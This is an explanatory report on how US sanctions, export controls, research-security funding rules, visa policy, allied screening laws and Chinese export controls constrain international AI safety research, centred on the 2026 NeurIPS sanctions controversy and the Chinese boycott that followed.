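Unlike most export controls, sanctions can bar Americans from providing any service to a listed organisation, even if no technology changes hands. IEEPA, the main sanctions statute, gives the President power over foreign-exchange transactions and dealings in property in which a foreign national has an interest. According to the Harvard Law Review, OFAC's Russia sanctions already cover certain cloud-based services, although BIS has long treated remote use of software as outside export control.

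OFAC treats a company as blocked if SDNs together own at least half of it, even if the company itself is not on the SDN list. The prohibitions also cover almost everyone who lives in a few countries, including Iran, Cuba and North Korea. China is not under a country-wide programme of this kind, so sanctions affect a Chinese university or company only if OFAC has listed it or its owners.

The Iran rules depend mainly on where a person lives, while the deemed-export rule depends on citizenship or permanent residency. The ban on services to Iran generally doesn't cover an Iranian citizen settled in London, but it does cover a French citizen living in Tehran. The Iranian citizen might still need a deemed-export licence to see controlled source code on a visit to a US laboratory.

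Some OFAC lists have much lighter consequences than the SDN list. One names companies that OFAC associates with China's military-industrial complex, including Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC. It bars Americans from trading those companies' publicly listed securities, but *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026), an analysis on an independent blog, points out that this restriction does not cover academic services.

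### The Berman Amendment

The Berman Amendment, which Congress passed in 1988 and broadened in 1994, bars the President from using IEEPA to regulate or prohibit the import or export of "informational materials". These include publications, films, photographs and artworks, in any format and whether or not anyone pays for them. Because the limit is part of IEEPA, it applies to a paper by an SDN as well as to one by an ordinary resident of Iran.

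The protection has gaps that matter for safety research. It excludes exports that the government controls to prevent weapons proliferation or terrorism, so it does not cover an unpublished report on producing a nerve agent. OFAC also reads the amendment as protecting only material that already exists in full at the time of the transaction. On that reading, an American may buy or reprint a finished Iranian paper, but commissioning a new one or substantially rewriting a draft is an unprotected service to its author.

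### Editing papers from Iran

OFAC applied this reading to scientific journals in September 2003, when it told the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a US-based engineering society with members worldwide, that it needed a licence to edit papers by authors in Iran. Without a licence, IEEE could still publish these papers exactly as they arrived, but without the corrections that other authors received.

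OFAC changed its position in April 2004, letting IEEE journals continue to peer-review and copyedit papers from Iran, Iraq, Cuba, Libya and Sudan, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026). It remained unclear whether substantial rewriting and co-authorship were allowed. Publishers' and writers' groups sued the government later that year, as did the Iranian Nobel laureate Shirin Ebadi.

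In December 2004 OFAC issued general licences for publishing work by authors in Iran, Cuba and Sudan. A general licence is a standing permission that people may use without applying. The licence for Iran, section 560.538 of OFAC's regulations, lets Americans co-write and substantively edit a written work, commission it in advance and pay royalties. It excludes dealings with the Iranian government, but for this purpose universities and research institutes do not count as government. Without that exception, the licence would be of little use to scientists at Iran's public universities.

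The licence covers written publications but not services for developing software. An American can write a paper on interpretability with a professor in Tehran, but may need a separate licence to help the professor build the program that the paper describes. Machine-learning researchers often do both at once, and the regulation contains little guidance on how to separate them.

The licence also does not cover every Iranian institution. If OFAC has separately blocked a university for its weapons work, an American who wants to edit its staff's papers has to rely on the Berman Amendment or ask for specific permission.

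### Peer review, joint research, travel and speaking

*The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* reports that no court has decided whether peer review is a forbidden service when the author belongs to an SDN. It might be allowed because the Berman Amendment also applies to blocked organisations, and because in 2004 OFAC accepted ordinary peer review for authors in embargoed countries. But reviewers' comments can shape a paper that is still changing, and the 2004 decision did not concern SDNs.

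The case for allowing review is stronger when reviewers judge an already finished manuscript. NeurIPS comes fairly close to this. Under its main-track handbook (NeurIPS, 2026), authors may answer reviewers' comments but may not submit a revised paper during the response period. If the paper is accepted, they may later add a page and make limited changes.

Accepting the paper raises another problem because at least one author has to register for the conference, and taking a registration fee from an SDN is a financial transaction with a blocked party. The Berman Amendment is a much weaker defence for taking that payment than for reading the manuscript, so an organiser might be allowed to review an SDN's paper but not to accept the registration fee.

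Joint research with an SDN carries more risk than reviewing its papers. Two teams that design experiments together exchange advice and labour for months before they have a finished publication, and OFAC could regard the American team's contribution as a service. The publishing licence for Iran would not cover a blocked Chinese institute.

Travel is somewhat easier because IEEPA exempts the ordinary costs of travelling to and from a country, such as fares, hotels and meals. The Cuban programme, which rests on an older statute, does restrict travel. The exemption does not cover services the traveller provides there, so an American can fly to Tehran to see colleagues but may need a licence to train them or advise their laboratory.

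OFAC's Iran regulations separately permit US organisers to provide conference services to people who live in Iran. If the event is in a third country, it must be open to the public and not designed for an Iranian audience. A large open conference in Australia should meet those conditions. Attending such conferences can still be difficult. Yasser Roudi, an Iranian-born professor at King's College London, told The Transmitter that he had never been to NeurIPS, partly because US visas take so long to obtain.

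The best guide on speaking at conferences is a 2024 settlement between OFAC and the Foundation for Global Political Exchange, a non-profit that wanted sanctioned people to speak at its events. OFAC accepted that letting them speak at a public conference was not a prohibited service under certain conditions, including that the organisers had no financial transactions with them and gave no technical assistance. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* stresses that the agreement was narrow and tied to its facts. An unpaid public talk by an SDN's chief scientist resembles what OFAC accepted, but a paid talk or an American's private tutorial for the scientist's team does not.

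### Huawei's peer reviewers in 2019

IEEE faced a similar problem in 2019, this time under export controls. After BIS put Huawei on the Entity List that May, IEEE told its journals not to use Huawei employees as reviewers or editors. It was concerned that these employees would see other authors' unpublished manuscripts. Huawei staff could still submit papers, present at IEEE conferences and keep their membership.

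IEEE asked the Commerce Department how the restrictions applied and readmitted Huawei's reviewers and editors within days. According to *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy*, Commerce clarified that peer review is not a controlled service under the EAR. That position is consistent with the EAR's exclusion for manuscripts intended for publication.

That reasoning applies more clearly to the manuscript than to other material submitted with it. NeurIPS encourages authors to submit code for reviewers to inspect in confidence. If American authors do not intend to release their code, a reviewer employed by Huawei would receive unpublished software from the United States, and the authors or the organisers might need a licence.

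The 2019 clarification came from Commerce and concerned the EAR, so it does not bind OFAC. Conference organisers who want the same certainty about SDNs would need an answer from OFAC.

### The NeurIPS handbook of March 2026

The NeurIPS Foundation, the California-based non-profit that runs the conference, published a handbook on 23 March 2026 stating that US law prohibited it from providing "services" to individuals representing sanctioned institutions. The foundation counted peer review, editing and publishing as services and concluded that it could not accept or publish those institutions' papers.

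The passage linked to OFAC's Sanctions List Search without defining "sanctioned institutions". That tool covers both the SDN list and OFAC's less restrictive lists, including the one that only restricts trade in securities. A reader who searched for Huawei would have found it and could reasonably have concluded that Huawei's researchers were banned.

Reuters named SMIC and Huawei, a former sponsor of the conference, among the excluded companies. The Wire China added the AI companies SenseTime, Megvii and CloudWalk, and understood the rule to also cover their collaborators. A university researcher could therefore have lost the chance to submit a paper because one co-author worked at Huawei.

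Press accounts differ on which lists the tool contained. The WIRED article *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics* says it included the BIS Entity List. The Transmitter and *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* identify it as OFAC's search tool, which covers OFAC's own lists, so WIRED's description is probably mistaken. The difference matters for safety research because Zhipu and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence are on the Entity List, and the first rule would have excluded both if WIRED were right.

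It is also unclear how new the restriction was. Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) reports that the conference had never before explicitly tied submissions to sanctions compliance, but Baptista, writing for Reuters on 27 March, describes the rule as an expansion of earlier restrictions.

The foundation reversed course on 27 March. In its apology, NeurIPS (2026) said it had linked to a tool covering "a significantly broader set of restrictions" than it had to follow, and blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers. It said the corrected policy was consistent with its past practice and with the policies of IEEE and the Association for Computing Machinery, another large publisher of computing research.

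The corrected rule, in NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility*, bars SDNs and anyone the foundation "reasonably believes represents or is affiliated with an SDN". Under the rule, NeurIPS will consider papers from institutions in the "Non-SDN" category, so Huawei and SMIC can submit again.

### What the law required

The table compares the two versions of the rule with US sanctions law.

| Author's institution | Rule of 23 March | Sanctions law | Corrected rule |
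|---|---|---|---|
| On the SDN list | Barred | Forbids most dealings, but protects informational materials | Barred |
| Only on OFAC's list of Chinese military-industrial companies | Barred | Forbids trade in the company's listed securities | Eligible |
| Only on the BIS Entity List | Probably eligible | Not applicable, though export controls limit what Americans may send | Eligible |
| Partly owned by an SDN, with a stake below 50% | Unclear | Ownership alone does not block it | Barred if NeurIPS considers it "affiliated" |

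The law gave NeurIPS no reason to reject papers from companies in the second row. A ban on trading a company's shares plainly does not cover peer review, and no OFAC ruling is needed to establish that. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* is therefore too pessimistic about Huawei when it calls the correction fragile for resting on the foundation's own judgement rather than on an OFAC ruling.

The warning is more justified for SDNs, but the corrected rule still overstates the law by calling peer review for them "strictly prohibited". No court has settled the point, and the Berman Amendment may protect some of this work. The foundation has good reason to avoid becoming the test case, because even an honest mistake can bring a fine, but OFAC or a court might allow more than its rule does.

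The word "affiliated" also covers more people than the ownership test does. If an SDN holds a 20% stake in an unlisted laboratory, OFAC would not treat the laboratory as blocked because of that stake, but NeurIPS could turn away a researcher who works there. Sanctions on an organisation do not automatically block its employees as individuals, so someone with a part-time post at an SDN might lawfully submit work done elsewhere and still fail the NeurIPS test.

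Even the corrected page describes OFAC as part of the State Department, although it is part of the Treasury. The mistake is minor, but an author who relied on it would ask the wrong department for advice.

The corrected rule may still exclude some Chinese authors, because the SDN list includes about 873 Chinese entities, according to *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* (Tang, 2026). The list is broader than The Wire China's description of it as one that targets drug traffickers and terrorist groups.

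Some researchers suggested moving the foundation out of US jurisdiction. Changing the venue alone would not be enough, because US sanctions bind the foundation even when it meets abroad, as it was already due to do in Sydney for the main 2026 conference. A foundation registered in another country would have more freedom, but its American reviewers and organisers would still have to obey US law. Roudi more modestly suggested that NeurIPS should tell researchers whether it had asked OFAC for an exemption.

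### The boycott and its effects

The China Computer Federation, the country's main society for computer scientists, responded on 25 March. 詹 (2026) reports in *中国科协、中国计算机学会发布声明!* that the federation urged all Chinese computer scientists to stop reviewing for NeurIPS and submitting papers to it. The federation also threatened to drop the conference from its list of recommended venues unless the organisers corrected their mistake.

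A day later the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), a national body that funds research projects and scientists' travel, accused NeurIPS of bringing "political hegemony into academic exchanges". CAST's *Statement* (2026) followed on 27 March, ending funding for attendance at NeurIPS 2026 and redirecting the money to Chinese conferences, or to foreign ones that respect Chinese scholars' rights. Scientists applying for CAST projects could no longer cite papers from NeurIPS 2026 as representative achievements.

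CAST would still recognise the academic influence of a NeurIPS paper if the relevant Chinese scientific society had evaluated it fairly. The refusal also concerns applications to CAST itself and does not bind every university or funder in China. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* says that CAST's decisions directly affect academic appointments and grants, but the terms of CAST's statement are narrower.

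NeurIPS had good reason to take a boycott seriously. Its 2025 meeting had 21,575 submissions and 21,921 technical reviewers (NeurIPS, 2025). Praas, Balland and colleagues (2025) analysed the accepted papers and found that China had become the largest contributor. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* gives mainland institutions a share of only about 12% to 15%. These findings are hard to reconcile unless the two analyses used different methods to count authors' affiliations. On either count, losing Chinese authors and reviewers would have damaged the conference.

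Chinese pressure was probably not the only reason for the reversal. NeurIPS attributes it to discovering its own error, and researchers outside China had also objected. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, announced on 26 March that she would not review papers for the conference. She welcomed the correction the next day but remained unhappy that academic publishing was "subject to unilateral U.S. control".

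The correction did not restore relations with CAST. The Wire China reported in April that the association still refused to credit NeurIPS 2026 papers. A Chinese scientist who had helped oversee reviewing for NeurIPS said that many colleagues had decided not to submit, fearing that a paper would look "politically incorrect" and harm their careers. Another researcher was undecided about submitting because his co-authors worked in different countries and organisations and had different priorities. The Wire China also reported that CAST and other national bodies had been asking the organisers of Chinese AI conferences how to make the events more competitive.

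These accounts come from a few people, some anonymous, and predate the May submission deadline. No public figures yet show how many papers Chinese institutions submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The Sydney meeting runs from 6 to 12 December, so attendance is not known either.

Some Chinese institutions are still involved. The organising committee includes a tutorial chair from Peking University and a track chair from the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group. 网易's *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026), an article on a Chinese news portal, reported on 2 December that Liu Tie-Yan had become the first invited speaker from a mainland Chinese university or research institute.

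## What do research-security policies demand of universities?

An American professor can legally write an open alignment paper with a colleague at Fudan University in Shanghai. But a Pentagon grant cannot fund the work, a National Science Foundation (NSF) grant may soon be barred from funding it too, and a consular officer could refuse a visa to the colleague's doctoral student. These limits come from research-security and immigration rules, which apply even when the EAR do not. Until recently, US funders mostly asked researchers to disclose their foreign ties and weighed the risk of each project. They are now moving towards bans based on government lists.

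### Disclosure and training

In January 2021, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33), ordering federal science agencies to collect similar information from all grant applicants. Senior researchers on a proposal must list their positions, paid or unpaid, and the support they receive for their research. Support includes non-monetary help, such as a visiting student paid by a foreign university. Writing a paper with a foreign colleague does not by itself count as a position or support.

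Universities that receive more than $50 million a year in federal science funding must also run a research-security programme covering cybersecurity, foreign travel, staff training and export controls. According to the AAU, an association of leading American research universities, agencies are still coordinating their standards and definitions under the memorandum, and the NSF has created a system for universities to report certain gifts and contracts from "countries of concern".

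The required paperwork has increased since then. NSF (2025) told universities that every proposal would need new certifications from 2 December 2025. UCSF, a medical university in San Francisco, lists notices from the same autumn about mandatory research-security training and certification about foreign talent programmes.

### Malign foreign talent programmes

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 bars people who take part in a "malign foreign talent recruitment program" from working on federally funded research. Under the Act, a programme is malign if it meets two conditions. First, it must offer the researcher a benefit, such as money or a title, in return for doing something on a list of harmful acts. The list includes transferring intellectual property without permission, recruiting others into the programme and hiding the arrangement from an employer or funder. Second, the sponsor must be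 linked to China, Iran, North Korea or Russia, or appear on a Pentagon list.

The Pentagon names six programmes as malign, including China's Thousand Talents Plan and Changjiang Scholar professorships, and also counts any other that meets the Act's definition. A part-time chair at a Chinese university could therefore be malign even if no list names it, so the professor would have to check the contract against the definition.

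Congress also protected ordinary scientific contact. The Act does not forbid researchers to publish, attend international conferences, advise foreign students or join projects with an open, two-way exchange of information. That protection does not apply if an institution on the Pentagon's section 1286 list funds, organises or manages the activity, so it narrows each time the Pentagon adds a university to the list.

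### The Pentagon's two lists

Section 1286 of the 2019 defence authorisation act requires the Pentagon to list foreign institutions that threaten the research it funds. The 23 July 2026 update names 130 institutions in China, Russia and Iran. China Daily's *US urged to end research cooperation curbs* (2026) reports that 88 are Chinese, including Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong universities, both newly added.

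The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2025 Lists Published in Response to Section 1286* states that, since the 2026 fiscal year began in October 2025, the department may not fund fundamental research that involves collaboration with a listed institution, its employees or its equipment. The rule covers the same open research that the EAR exclude from export controls, so planning to publish the results does not exempt a project. AAU's *Provisions of Interest from the Final FY26 NDAA Conference Agreement* records that Congress extended the funding limit in the 2026 defence act.

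The list leaves some doubt about who is covered. It includes the Chinese Academy of Sciences "and select affiliates", followed by ten institutes and centres. The Institute of Computing Technology is among them, but the academy's Institute of Automation in Beijing, which does a great deal of AI research, is not. A cautious university would probably treat the whole academy as listed. The only part of Tsinghua University on the list is its Center for International Security and Strategy, and Peking and Zhejiang universities are not on it.

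The department also warns that working with a person affiliated with a listed institution "may negatively impact their eligibility for federal funding". This goes further than a ban on spending Pentagon money, because it could deter a professor from joining a project funded by a private foundation. The University of Illinois has told its researchers to use "extreme caution" with informal as well as formal collaborations.

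The Section 1260H list names companies that the Pentagon links to the Chinese military and that operate in the United States. According to WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026), the 8 June update added 65 entities and removed ten. The Next Web's *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree to its Chinese military companies* puts the new total at 188, including the AI developers Alibaba and Baidu.

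The 1260H list mainly affects defence contracts. The Pentagon has been barred from signing or renewing contracts directly with listed companies since 30 June 2026, and a ban on indirect contracting follows a year later. *Fox in the Henhouse*, a report by investigators for the House Select Committee on the CCP, criticised the Pentagon for still allowing fundamental research with these companies. The NSF has now announced a policy that would bar the researchers it funds from doing such research.

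The Pentagon has also begun to check universities' compliance. In October, Peck's *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had ordered 30 universities to review their foreign ties or risk losing federal money. More than 80 collaborations with Chinese institutions ended as a result, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar* (2026). The committee's announcement does not name the fields involved, so it is unclear whether any of the collaborations concerned AI safety.

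### From risk review to a ban at the NSF

In 2024 the NSF began a risk review called TRUST, starting with quantum research. Reviewers checked whether researchers had foreign appointments or support, whether they had failed to disclose anything, and whether the work had foreseeable national security uses. The NSF could then ask the university to reduce a risk instead of rejecting the project itself.

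On 8 July 2026 the NSF announced that it would stop making this trade-off for listed partners. Steptoe's *New NSF Policy on Collaborations with Restricted Entities Raises Significant Compliance Risks*, a law firm's summary, describes three restrictions:

- NSF money may not pay for research in collaboration with a listed organisation or its employees.
- Senior researchers may not work with such an organisation, or its employees, on research that their NSF award funds.
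- Senior researchers may not hold a post at a listed organisation or take research support from one.

The third restriction lasts for the length of the award, according to the University of Rochester's *NSF policy restricting collaborations with certain foreign entities*. It also applies outside the funded project, so a professor with an NSF grant for climate modelling would have to give up an unrelated visiting post at a listed university.

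The policy draws on 12 lists, according to Ohio State University's *NSF announces intent to prohibit funds used on select restricted party lists*. They include both Pentagon lists, BIS's Entity List and lists from the Treasury and State departments. UCSF notes that the government created these lists under different laws for different purposes, and that their legal effects differ.

Americans may write open papers on AI safety with staff of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, although it is on the Entity List, but under the new policy they could not use an NSF grant to support such a paper. They also could not use one to run a joint safety test with Alibaba.

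The NSF ban covers "nearly all Chinese research institutions", according to a *Science* report quoted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists*. That may be an overstatement, because the 1286 list omits Peking and Zhejiang universities and most of Tsinghua. A researcher would still have to check the other 11 lists before approaching these universities.

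The NSF has not defined "research in collaboration with". Steptoe advises universities to consider joint papers, data sharing and visiting scholars, and warns that even buying standard research tools from a listed company might count. Downloading Alibaba's published model weights probably does not count, since nobody at Alibaba takes part in the research. It is less clear whether paying Alibaba to run the experiments on its servers would count.

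Universities and senior researchers will have to certify that they comply, so a mistake could be expensive. Under the False Claims Act, a reckless false statement can count as a knowing one.

The start date is also unclear. The NSF said only that it intended to apply the policy in the 2027 fiscal year, which began on 1 October 2026. The University of South Alabama tells staff in *Research Security* that the agency has already begun incorporating the restrictions. A professor seeking an NSF grant now would be wise to assume that the restrictions apply.

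### China's objections in July 2026

China objected to both measures within a month. On 29 July its Commerce Ministry expressed "strong dissatisfaction and firm opposition" to the new 1286 list and accused Washington of overstretching the idea of national security, according to China Daily. MLex's *China vows support for research institutions targeted by US sanctions* (2026) reports that the ministry also promised to support the listed institutions. Science and Technology Daily's staff article *NSF's China Entity Ban Risks Undermining Scientific Collaboration* (2026) criticized the NSF policy the same day.

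The Department of War says it listed these institutions because they "have been confirmed" to make the misuse of US-funded research more likely. Its announcement gives no evidence about any individual university, so outsiders cannot judge whether Fudan's computer scientists pose the same risk as an army engineering college on the list.

### Bills in Congress

Congress considered going further in 2025, when John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, proposed the SAFE Research Act as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-8* (2025) would have barred federal research awards to anyone who was affiliated with a "hostile foreign entity" or had research collaborators who were. The House included it in its version of the bill, but the final act left it out, according to the University of Washington's *FY26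 NDAA Conference Bill Is Released* (2025).

Universities had opposed the proposal. In an October 2025 letter, the AAU and another university association predicted an "unquestionable chilling effect". They objected to mandatory reporting of gifts of any value, conferences, mentoring and personal travel. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, said the bill's limit on teaching relationships contradicted the exemptions in the CHIPS Act, according to the American Institute of Physics.

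Moolenaar introduced another bill, the SIRA Act, in May 2026. The *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would forbid the use of any federal research award for collaboration with organisations on 14 named lists, or on other lists that the President or certain departments designate. It expressly counts co-written papers, shared data and software, and joint supervision of students as collaboration.

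SIRA restricts how federal grant money is used, so a professor could keep a federal grant and work with a listed university on a separate project funded by a foundation. SAFE would have restricted the professor's other work too, and the professor could have lost the grant over the same partnership.

SIRA is also broader than the Pentagon's current rule in whom it covers. The Pentagon's ban extends to a listed institution's employees, while SIRA's covers any "individual associated with" the institution, an undefined phrase that could include a doctoral student. Agencies could waive SIRA's ban for a clearly defined scientific, public health or national security purpose that they could not reasonably achieve otherwise, but they would have to justify each waiver to Congress within 30 days. A joint test of a dangerous model might qualify, though officials might hesitate to sign the waiver.

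SIRA was not law by 19 October 2026, when Moolenaar was still urging Congress to pass it. The next defence act may bring other changes. According to the AAU, the Senate committee's version would make the Pentagon's research-security programme permanent and require a chief research security officer at universities that receive more than $50 million a year in federal research funding. The full House had passed its own version by mid-October (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

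### Visas and the science agreement

Proclamation 10043, which President Trump issued in May 2020, keeps some Chinese graduate students and researchers out of the United States. It applies to people seeking a student (F) or exchange-visitor (J) visa who have worked, studied or done research at, or received funding from, an institution that supports China's "military-civil fusion strategy", its policy of using civilian technology for military ends. Undergraduates are exempt, as are people in fields the State Department decides would not help the strategy. The proclamation has no end date.

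The government has never published the list of institutions it uses for these visa decisions. An applicant may therefore learn that a former university is on the list only when a consular officer refuses the visa. The rule depends on the applicant's history rather than on what they will see in the United States, so it can still cover someone who intends to do only published research.

The proclamation does not cover people on H-1B work visas, but employers have faced a $100,000 payment for certain H-1B petitions. The AAU reported in June 2026 that a district court had ruled the payment unlawful, but that the judge had paused the ruling while the government sought a stay from the appeals court.

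US and Chinese government science agencies cooperate under an agreement that dates from 1979. In December 2024 the two countries renewed it for five years with a narrower scope. The new text covers basic research and adds terms on researchers' safety and access to data. According to the State Department, it does not support work on critical and emerging technologies.

That exclusion appears to cover AI safety, because the White House's 2024 list of critical and emerging technologies includes, under AI, "technologies for improving AI safety, trust, security, and responsible use". American and Chinese agencies can therefore use the agreement for earthquake research but probably not for evaluating language models. The agreement governs cooperation between government bodies, so it neither forbids nor supports collaboration between two universities.

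### One project, approval by approval

Suppose a professor at a US university has an NSF grant to study how AI models deceive their users. The professor wants to build an open test for deception with a group at a Chinese university that is not on any US list. The two groups plan to publish everything. The Chinese group would lend computing time and send a doctoral student to the US for a year, and its university has offered the professor a part-time chair.

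The professor's export-control office will probably clear the work quickly under the fundamental research exclusion. The office also checks the names of the university, the colleague and the student. It should ask who else funds the Chinese laboratory, because support from a company on the 1260H list could make that company a partner too.

The professor next reports the borrowed computing time and the student's salary to the NSF as support. If the contract for the chair obliges the professor to recruit other scientists or keep the arrangement secret, it probably counts as a malign talent programme and the professor must decline. A plain invitation to give open lectures should be safe. The professor also needs up-to-date training before submitting another proposal.

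The university then has to sign any agreement with the Chinese institution and approve travel to China. Its lawyers may ask for changes that no regulation requires, such as a ban on taking university laptops abroad, or they may refuse approval. Federal rules don't require a university to approve a lawful collaboration, and if something goes wrong, the university could lose far more than one small project is worth.

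The student's visa is the hardest part to predict. The Chinese university is not on any public list, but the student may have earned a first degree at a university that the State Department associates with military-civil fusion. If the officer refuses the visa, the student can still contribute from China, where the proclamation has no effect.

If the Pentagon added the Chinese university to the 1286 list halfway through the project, the EAR would still permit the joint paper. The NSF's policy, however, would stop the grant from paying for the collaboration and bar the professor from taking computing time or a post from the university while the award lasts. It is unclear whether the NSF will apply the policy to existing grants, but Steptoe recommends reviewing them anyway.

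The professor might continue with money from a private foundation. According to Steptoe, the NSF's ban on collaboration applies to research that the NSF award funds, so a truly separate project should be allowed, but keeping the two apart is difficult in practice. A doctoral student on the NSF grant could not work on the other project during hours the grant pays for, and results that fed back into the funded work would raise doubts about whether the projects were separate. The professor would also have to consider the Pentagon's warning about future eligibility. Many professors would probably find a partner in another country instead.

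### How allied countries screen research

US allies have their own rules, which could affect the professor's choice of a third partner. These countries differ in whether they examine a researcher's nationality, the researcher's ties or the technology.

| Place | Main instrument | Whom it screens | Is AI named? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Academic Technology Approval Scheme | Foreign postgraduates and researchers in sensitive subjects, except nationals of the EU, the US and some other allies | Yes, as a subject |
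| Canada | Policy on Sensitive Technology Research and Affiliations of Concern (2024) | Researchers named in applications for federal grants | Yes |
| Australia | Defence Trade Controls Amendment Act 2024 | Foreign persons who receive listed technology, with many nationalities exempt | No general entry |
| Japan | Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act, with wider deemed-export guidance since 2022 | Non-residents, and residents under strong foreign influence | No general entry |
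| European Union | Council Recommendation on research security (2024), which is not binding | Partners and projects, according to risk | Yes, in a related list of critical technologies |

Canada's policy most resembles the new American ones. If a project aims to advance a listed technology, such as AI, no researcher named in the application may be currently affiliated with or funded by an institution on a government list. The policy does not cover projects that only use existing technology, so a sociologist could study chatbot users with a colleague from a listed university. An alignment team developing a new training method would be more likely to fall under the restriction.

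Japan's approach is based on foreign influence rather than nationality. A Japanese citizen who works under contract for a foreign government, or who gets a quarter or more of their income from one, can count as a foreign recipient of controlled technology. Under American deemed-export law, such ties would not make a US citizen a foreign recipient.

### Australia's offence of supplying technology at home

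Until 2024, Australian law controlled sending listed technology abroad but generally not giving it to a foreigner inside the country. The Defence Trade Controls Amendment Act created an offence covering these transfers within Australia, as part of a deal that eased defence trade with the United States and Britain. The offence took effect on 1 September 2024, and penalties have applied since 1 March 2025. The maximum penalty is ten years in prison, a fine of 2,500 penalty units (more than A$800,000), or both.

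A person commits the offence by supplying technology on the Defence and Strategic Goods List to a foreign person in Australia without a permit, unless an exception applies. Australian citizens and permanent residents are not foreign persons. Parliament made exceptions for British and American recipients and for citizens and permanent residents of about 25 other countries, including Canada, Japan, Germany and South Korea but not China.

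A professor in Melbourne could show unpublished details of a controlled chip design to a German doctoral student without a permit, but would need one to show them to a Chinese student. The US deemed-export rule works similarly but has no equally simple exemption by nationality.

The Act also has an exception for fundamental research on dual-use technology. It covers basic or applied research whose results the researchers intend to make public, or would ordinarily publish or share broadly, provided that no defence or security restriction applies to disclosing them. Australian universities had pressed for this exception because the first draft seemed likely to restrict ordinary laboratory work.

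Most alignment research should not need a permit even without the exception, because the Australian list, like the American one, has no general entry for AI models. But an Australian team testing a model on biology would have to check each foreign member's citizenship before sharing transcripts that reveal how to produce a listed pathogen.

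## What does China restrict from its side?

A Chinese laboratory can freely send most of its AI methods and tools abroad, and can share anything it has already published. An unpublished model near the frontier is harder to send. Since 16 October 2026, Chinese exporters have had to register certain transfers of advanced AI technology with the government, and a proposal published that day would require licences for many of those transfers. Data law may also apply to test results. Under a counter-sanctions law, foreign partners can face claims in China for obeying US restrictions.

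### Two systems of export control

China controls technology exports through two partly overlapping systems, as the law firm Han Kun explains in its guide *AI 企业出海（三）* (刘, 蒋 and colleagues, 2026). The Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, covers military, nuclear and dual-use items. A separate catalogue under foreign-trade law lists technologies that exporters may not send abroad or may send only with a licence. The July 2025 notice revising the catalogue places dual-use technologies under the export-control system.

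The Export Control Law can apply inside China, much like the US deemed-export rule. It covers Chinese citizens and organisations that provide controlled items to foreigners. In October 2025, for example, the Commerce Ministry issued a notice on rare-earth technology with separate forms for technology going abroad and technology supplied within China (商务部, 2025).

Unlike the EAR, that notice also made it an offence to publish controlled technology without permission, though it exempted basic research and technology already in the public domain. The fine under the Export Control Law starts at 500,000 yuan (about US$70,000), even if the offender earned nothing. A month later, China agreed to suspend its new rare-earth controls, so the notice matters here mainly as a sign of how the ministry might treat AI technology under the same law.

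The catalogue has restricted a few AI technologies, such as personalised recommendation, since 2020. An exporter of restricted technology asks the authorities for a letter of intent, which they have 30 working days to grant or refuse. The exporter may hold substantive negotiations with the foreign party only after receiving the letter. After signing a contract, the exporter applies for the licence. A laboratory therefore cannot settle the terms of a safety test with a foreign evaluator and seek permission afterwards.

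Universities may have more room than companies. In a study for the Dutch government, Qiao-Franco, Creemers and colleagues find that China avoids blanket rules for research institutions and uses flexible tools to keep exchange open where it wants to. That flexibility helps a university only while officials favour the project.

### The October 2026 proposal

The Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue. The proposal would ban exports of 14 and restrict exports of the other 26. Of the 40, 23 are in AI, and the official announcement, 商务部 (2026), groups these under large models, agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence), computing clusters and information processing.

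The proposed export bans cover the core technology of large models trained on China's "core data", the most sensitive class in its data law. They also cover high-performance agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work, according to 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026). A third ban covers using AI to generate and alter malicious code.

Other large models would need a licence if they met any one of several conditions. 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, a Chinese magazine article on the draft, lists them:

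- training on "important data", a less sensitive class than core data;
- at least 10^26 operations of training computation;
- at least 2 trillion parameters (individual weights);
- abilities that rank among the top ten in the world.

The computation threshold is the same as in the former US entry for model weights. The ranking condition is less predictable because a competitor's new release could move a model into or out of the top ten.

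The draft names no models. PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026) lists Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max as having more than 2 trillion parameters. 荣 adds Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, whose weights are closed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion parameters but ranks in the top ten. Because DeepSeek has published the model's weights, 荣 expects the proposal to have little practical effect on it or on the open versions of Kimi and Qwen.

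Agents have their own thresholds. One applies to technology that can break a task into a chain of at least 20 steps with 80% accuracy and complete 90% of the steps. Others apply to systems that coordinate at least 60 agents at once or choose reliably among 200 outside tools. 荣 thinks the productivity agents of Tencent, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu could all fall under the restrictions if the companies transferred the technology abroad.

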